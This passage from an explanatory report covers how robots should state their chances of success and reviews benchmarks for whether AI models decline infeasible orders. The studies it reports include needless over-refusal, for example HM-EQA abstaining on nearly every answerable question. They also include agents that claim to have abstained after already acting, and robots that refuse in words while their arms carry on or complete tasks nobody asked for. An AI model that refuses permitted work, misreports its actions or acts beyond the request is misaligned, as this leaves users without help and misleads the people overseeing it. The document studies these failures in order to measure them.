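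A frequency such as "about 7 times in 10" shows that failures are normal and is easy to say aloud. Sheidlower and colleagues always gave a frequency and a percentage together, so their results do not show which works better. Either way, the number should refer to the whole task. If the robot says that it picks up mugs 8 times in 10, the person may think this is their chance of getting the mug. The actual chance is lower because the robot also has to drive and carry the mug.

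The robot should give its estimate first, because the estimate is specific to this mug in this kitchen. Its record lets the person check where the estimate comes from, provided that the record covers the same task in similar conditions. The related tasks matched badly in the study by Sheidlower and colleagues, so a robot should hesitate to cite its success with soup cans when somebody asks about a bottle.

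After only a few attempts, the robot should give the number of successes and attempts as well as the percentage. Four successes in five attempts is 80%, but that result is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 96%. "It has worked four times out of five" tells the person how little evidence there is, while "80%" could also come from 500 attempts. If the robot has never tried the task and its software assumes a success probability of 0.5, it should say that it has never tried, because "50%" would sound like a measurement.

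The robot must also decide which failure to mention. Sheidlower and colleagues told people only the most likely one, but they recommend that developers report the worst as well. For the green mug, the most likely failure is that the robot cannot pick it up, which wastes a minute, and the worst is that the mug breaks. A sensible rule is to name the most likely failure and add the worst if it would cause real damage or if the person could do something to prevent it.

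Serious failures are usually rare, which makes their probability hard to estimate. If the robot dropped the mug in one of 25 practice grasps, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 20%. The robot can say that it might drop the mug, but it should not give a precise probability.

The robot should also warn people about failures they might miss. In the betting study, failed grasps and freezing seemed to hurt the robot's reputation more than handling the wrong object, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. When the robot threw away a reusable thermos instead of the plastic bottle, 42% of viewers thought it had succeeded. People can easily see that a robot has failed to pick up a mug, but they may not notice that it has brought a guest's mug instead of theirs. If the robot is unsure which mug is which, it should say so before it sets off.

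### Two statements about the green mug

A poor statement would be: "I have good confidence in this task. My success probability is 0.684." It leaves out what the robot will bring and what could go wrong. The three decimals suggest more precision than the robot has, since its practice runs are compatible with any success probability from 0.52 to 0.78. Many people would also not call a plan good if it fails three times in ten.

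A better statement would be: "I can try to bring you the green mug, which would take about a minute. I expect it to work about 7 times in 10. If I fail, it will most likely be because I can't pick the mug up, but I could also drop it. Shall I try?"

Most people will want to hear about this much. If they ask how sure the robot is, it can add, "I'm not very sure. I've only practised picking up mugs 25 times, so it could be closer to 5 or 8 times in 10." For a task that almost always works and can do no damage, the robot can skip the forecast unless somebody asks. If the green mug is an heirloom, the robot should first mention the risk of dropping it.

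## Testing whether a robot notices, asks and declines correctly

A robot can fail at any step from noticing an obstacle to proposing an alternative. RoboAbstention (Yeke et al., May 2026), the benchmark that the eight categories of abstention come from, tests only whether a model holds back from an order it should not simply carry out.

### From photographs to orders

The benchmark has 6,069 instructions for 1,250 photographs, 250 from each of five robotics datasets. Yeke and colleagues generated the instructions in three steps:

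1. A vision-language model describes the photograph in a fixed format. It lists the objects with their colour, size, state and location, and notes whether each weighs more than about 10 kg. It also names some objects that are absent.
2. Fixed rules search the description for problems, such as two bowls of the same colour, a keyboard that is larger than a cup, or a monitor that is already off.
3. A program fills in one of 171 templates. If there are two red bowls, for example, it may produce "pick up the red bowl".

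Anyone can trace why an instruction was labelled as a case for abstention. But the rules use only the description, and Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in it can produce a wrong label. The absent objects are also fairly easy to recognise as absent, because the model had to name things that would be surprising in that kind of room. People are more likely to ask a household robot for something that is usually there, such as a mug.

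Each tested model receives a photograph and an instruction and replies in text. A judging model, GPT-5.4 Mini, then classifies the reply as a plan to act or an abstention. To validate the judge, four people labelled 200 replies. All four agreed on 180 and settled the rest by discussion. GPT-5.4 Mini matched their labels on 195 replies. It classified two of the 53 abstentions as plans and three of the 147 plans as abstentions. Three other candidate judges did slightly worse. When GPT-5.4 Mini classified 50 replies ten times each, it gave the same result every time for 48.

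### How often models held back

The best of the six main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 26.4%, Llama 4 Maverick on 18.8%, GPT-5.4 on 12.9% and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind (2026) introduced in April as a reasoning model for robots, abstained on only 16.5%.

| Category | Instructions | Average of six models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 |
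|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | 1,250 | 41.3% | 75.2% | 31.7% |
| Ambiguous referent | 420 | 2.6% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Underspecified intent | 1,246 | 12.0% | 20.5% | 2.6% |
| Subjective intent | 242 | 25.0% | 31.8% | 60.3% |
| Physical infeasibility | 50 | 9.3% | 26.0% | 6.0% |
| Missing capability | 1,067 | 17.9% | 44.8% | 19.6% |
| Contradictory instructions | 837 | 23.7% | 36.3% | 16.6% |
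| False premise | 957 | 11.6% | 28.5% | 7.0% |

The models were much more likely to point out that an object was missing than to ask which of two objects the person meant. The abstention rate for ambiguous referents was 2.6%, hardly more than the share of plans that the judge mistook for abstentions in the validation (3 of 147, or 2.0%), so the true rate may be close to zero. Some of the ambiguous orders, such as those about identical bowls, may not need a question.

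More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 Mini abstain. It abstained on 14.2% of instructions with no reasoning, 14.8% with a little, 11.6% with a medium amount and 9.8% with a lot. For underspecified instructions, the rate fell from 17.7% to 5.1%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons more may construct a workaround instead of recognising that it should stop. Model size also made little difference, as GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions all abstained on between 12% and 15% of instructions.

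The researchers had GPT-5.4 Mini sort the 5,289 cases in which GPT-5.4 failed to abstain by type of error. In the largest group (964 cases), GPT-5.4 arbitrarily chose one of several possible targets. In 702 cases, it treated an uncertain identification of an object as certain (overconfident grounding), and in 430 it invented a target, such as a red card beside a box. Other replies proposed squeezing an object to see whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch. Several groups overlap, so the counts are only a rough guide.

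These results may not hold for current models. The benchmark's project page lists the same models as the paper and has no result for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the successor to the robotics model in the table.

### The effect of the prompt

The low rates partly reflect the prompt, which told the models to be "action-oriented" and to reply with what they would do to complete the task. It did not mention that they could decline. Yeke and colleagues therefore tried other prompts on 1,000 of the instructions:

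| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| With rules for when to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| With rules and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The models could evidently recognise most of these problems once they were allowed to object. But the rules closely follow the benchmark's eight categories, and the examples include one from each, so the models had guidance on the kinds of problem in the test. The results don't show how the models would respond to other kinds, such as an order from somebody without the authority to give it.

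### Needless abstention

Robots should abstain on every instruction in RoboAbstention, so a robot that declined every order would score 100%. A score of 93.6% could therefore reflect good judgement or a habit of declining. Neither the main results nor the appendices measure how often the models abstain needlessly. The only order a robot should carry out, picking up a blue sponge beside a sink, is one of the examples in the prompts.

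Wu and colleagues measured needless abstention, though with questions instead of orders. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, pairs 1,636 questions that a robot cannot answer from what it has seen with 1,636 that it can. They added either a general or a detailed prompt about abstaining to two systems, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and HM-EQA, which explores a simulated building to find the answer. The last column in the table is derived from their published figures.

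| System | Prompt | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Original | 29% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | General | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Detailed | 62% | 41% |
| HM-EQA | Original | 27% | 21% |
| HM-EQA | General | 82% | 65% |
| HM-EQA | Detailed | 99.5% | 100% |

With the detailed prompt, HM-EQA abstained on all but one of 368 questions. RoboAbstention's measure would give HM-EQA 99.5%, higher than any model scored on that benchmark, even though HM-EQA had become useless. An abstention rate therefore means little unless the test also includes tasks that the robot should carry out. This result doesn't prove that the prompts in RoboAbstention did similar harm, since the models and tasks were different.

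*Cartender* (2026), a system that drives a simulated car according to spoken-style requests, shows the same trade-off. A learned check reduced the share of infeasible requests it carried out from 53% to 14% but, in a separate measurement, also reduced the share of feasible requests it fulfilled from 61.6% to 43.8%. A robot's makers therefore need to measure both needless refusals and failures to stop. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes the opposite gap in tests of language models, where researchers have good ways to measure needless refusals but not failures to stop.

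### Other limits of the score

RoboAbstention counts asking and declining as the same outcome. If a robot is asked for a blue mug that is out of reach, "Which mug do you mean?" is therefore a correct response. The judge is also instructed to count a proposal to do something else as abstention, so a robot that announced it would bring the green mug instead could get full credit without waiting for approval.

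Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 13 of the 50 instructions about physical infeasibility, which is compatible with a true rate between 16% and 40%. The models also could not judge reach, because the prompt describes the robot as able to handle objects "within reach" but does not give its arm length. Each test ends after one written reply, so it cannot show whether a robot uses the answer to its question well or keeps its arm still after declining.

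### Matched pairs

A better test would give the robot the same order in two versions of a scene, one where it can carry out the order and one where it can't. For the mug, the order could always be "Bring the blue mug", with only the height of the shelf changing between 1.0 m and 1.6 m, so the robot would have to notice the height.

Using the same words matters because models can learn to abstain from the wording alone. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on examples from their benchmark, its accuracy at deciding when to abstain rose from 60% to 87%. But it was almost as accurate with random images, and so was a program that only counted words. Questions that began with "who", for instance, were often unanswerable. A robot that relied on such cues would respond to the same instruction in the same way whether the mug was on the counter or out of reach.

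*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 matched pairs of tasks to test software agents, which do things such as booking travel and managing files. Each pair contains a task the agent should carry out and a version with one change that means it should not. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores 0%, and choosing at random scores at most 25% on average.

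The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the feasible tasks but abstained correctly in only 65.4% of the others, while Claude acted correctly in 76.5% and abstained correctly in 79.0%. Results should include both rates as well as the paired score, because a household might accept some extra questions from a robot that handles glass but not from one that only picks up laundry.

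Liu and colleagues also checked the agents' actions separately from their replies. In tasks that called for abstention, the agents held back and said so in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8%, they took no critical action but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. In 2.6%, they claimed to have abstained, but in most of these runs they had already taken the action. A robot making the same error might say it will leave a mug where it is after picking it up.

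### Removing what every success used

Writing infeasible tasks by hand is slow, and it is easy to overlook a way of doing them. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, developed an automatic method called FeasiGen, also for software agents:

1. Choose a solvable task with a fixed list of tools, *T*.
2. Have several models carry it out, and record the set of tools used in each successful run, *S*₁ to *S*ₖ.
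3. Find the tools that appear in every set: *C* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₖ.
4. Remove them, which leaves the list *T*′ = *T* \ *C*.

Suppose the task is to pay a bill. One agent looks up the bill and pays it, another finds the amount in a message and pays, and a third converts the currency first. Only the payment tool appears in all three runs, so removing it should make the task impossible. Removing the currency converter would leave the other two methods intact.

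The researchers used three models as problem solvers to turn 2,327 tasks into 1,036 infeasible ones. Two people independently checked a sample of 283 and, after discussing their disagreements, confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the 15 errors, another tool could replace the one FeasiGen had removed. For example, it had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two others, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have supplied. The annotators gave no clear reason for the remaining five. These errors are unsurprising, because three successes with the same tool do not prove that every possible solution needs it.

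Engineers could adapt the method to robots by removing skills or parts instead of software tools. Suppose a robot's body has a lift that raises the arm's reach from 1.2 m to 1.7 m, and every successful attempt to fetch the blue mug uses it. Locking the lift should make the task infeasible without changing the instruction or the kitchen. But if the kitchen also has a ramp to a raised platform, the robot might still get the mug. Cheng and colleagues limit their method to fixed lists of tools for this reason, and a kitchen rarely has such a list. A person should therefore check that each task is infeasible, or a symbolic planner could try to prove that its model contains no plan for the task.

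Each agent in the tests had to judge whether a task was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 went ahead with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, the lowest rate among nine models; the highest was 73.9%. Reasoning helped two of the three models tested with and without it but made the largest slightly worse, so the finding from RoboAbstention does not always hold.

Using one model to plan and another to act brought the lowest rate down to 2.6%. However, Cheng and colleagues tested these combinations only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that stopped too readily would also have done well. The 93.6% for RoboAbstention has the same weakness.

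### Scoring each part of the response

One number cannot show whether a robot failed to notice the obstacle or noticed it and explained it badly. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) separates some of these abilities by giving different scores for carrying out feasible orders, asking about ambiguous ones and rejecting impossible ones. A fuller test of the mug task could use these scores:

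| Ability | What to measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | How often the robot notices obstacles, and how often it reports one that isn't there | It says that a shelf at 1.0 m is too high |
| Choice of response | Whether it acts, asks or declines as appropriate | It asks which mug, though it can reach neither |
| Question | Whether the answer lets it choose the right action | It asks about size when both mugs are large |
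| Use of the answer | Whether it does what the person meant | It hears "the one by the sink" and brings the other |
| Explanation | Whether it names the real obstacle | It says that it can't see the mug |
| Alternative | Whether it can do what it offers, and whether the person accepts | It offers a mug on an even higher shelf |

Scoring a robot's explanation requires a record of the true obstacle. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) provides such a record for photographs of homes and offices, with human-written reasons why an order is infeasible. With a real robot, testers could also remove the obstacle the robot names. If it says the shelf is too high, they could put the mug on the counter and repeat the order. If the robot still refuses, its explanation was wrong or incomplete.

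Tests of how a robot asks questions and uses the answers should have real people reply in their own words. People may give an answer that was not among the options, change their minds or misunderstand the question. A script that always supplies the missing detail would hide these problems. The same people can then judge whether the alternative the robot proposes is acceptable.

The labels need checking too. For *OGAM* (2026), a language model labelled 87 robot instructions as feasible, infeasible or hazardous, and human reviewers agreed with 74 of the labels. Most of the disagreements were about instructions to put something "in" an object that is not a container, such as a plate. If people cannot agree whether an instruction is feasible, a test should leave it out or accept more than one response.

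### Watching the robot move

A robot can refuse a request in writing and still move its arm to carry it out, as Sun and colleagues found with harmful requests. Testers therefore have to record the robot's movements as well as its words.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) count a robot as holding still only if its hand moves less than 5 cm, it touches nothing and it completes no task. They tested six learned policies in a simulated kitchen from 200 starting positions, changing only the instruction. When the instruction was empty, all six policies moved every time, and five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs.

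Two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model also received impossible orders, such as "paint the cabinet red". Neither ever held still; one completed an unrequested task in 61% of runs and the other in 73%. Given feasible orders, they completed the right task in more than 90% of runs. The instruction therefore affected which task they did but not whether they started one.

The attempted fixes show why tests should include feasible orders and several kinds of bad ones. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not keep any of the policies still, and it reduced one policy's success on normal tasks from 75.5% to 1.0%. Jang and colleagues also trained GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty, vague or meaningless. It then completed no tasks when given such inputs, though its arm often drifted. But it still moved every time an order named an absent object, and it completed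 some other task in 66% to 70% of those runs, so it had not learned to check whether an order was feasible.

Unwanted movement can also be dangerous. In the *OGAM* tests, the simulated robot caused hazards that nobody had asked for in 13 of 87 runs, including tipped wine bottles and a stove left on. Testers should begin in simulation, where *Leap-VLA* (2026) offers an easy way to generate infeasible orders. It takes instructions from other scenes and keeps those that name at least one object missing from the simulator's list. A smaller set of tests on a real robot can then cover problems that a simulator may miss, such as glare on the camera or a mug that is heavier than it looks.

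### When most alarms are false

When infeasible tasks are rare, even a good detector may stop more feasible tasks than infeasible ones. Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 tasks, 50 of them infeasible, and its detector flags 90% of the infeasible tasks and 10% of the feasible ones. The detector would stop 45 infeasible tasks and 95 feasible ones.

| | Infeasible tasks | Feasible tasks | Total |
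|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stops | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Robot goes ahead | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 stopped tasks, or 32%, are infeasible. In general, if *b* is the share of infeasible tasks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of justified stops is:

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same detector would look much better on a test in which half the tasks were infeasible, because 90% of its stops would then be justified. A developer who saw only that figure might not expect people at home to complain about needless refusals.

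When infeasible tasks are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than detecting the last few of them. In the example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would increase the share of justified stops only from 32% to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would increase it to 83%.

A robot can also check an alarm itself, for example by measuring the shelf, before asking anyone. If this check has the same error rates as the detector and its errors are independent of the detector's, it confirms the alarm for about 40 of the 45 infeasible tasks and about 10 of the 95 feasible ones. Roughly 81% of the remaining stops are then justified, but the robot goes ahead with about 10 infeasible tasks instead of 5. Asking the same language model again would help less, because its errors would not be independent.

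The 5% is an assumption, and the real share will differ between homes. Developers should therefore measure detection and false alarms separately, then calculate the result for several shares. They also need to test many feasible tasks, because a robot that raises no false alarms in 100 of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.7%. At that rate, only 56% of its stops in the example would be justified.
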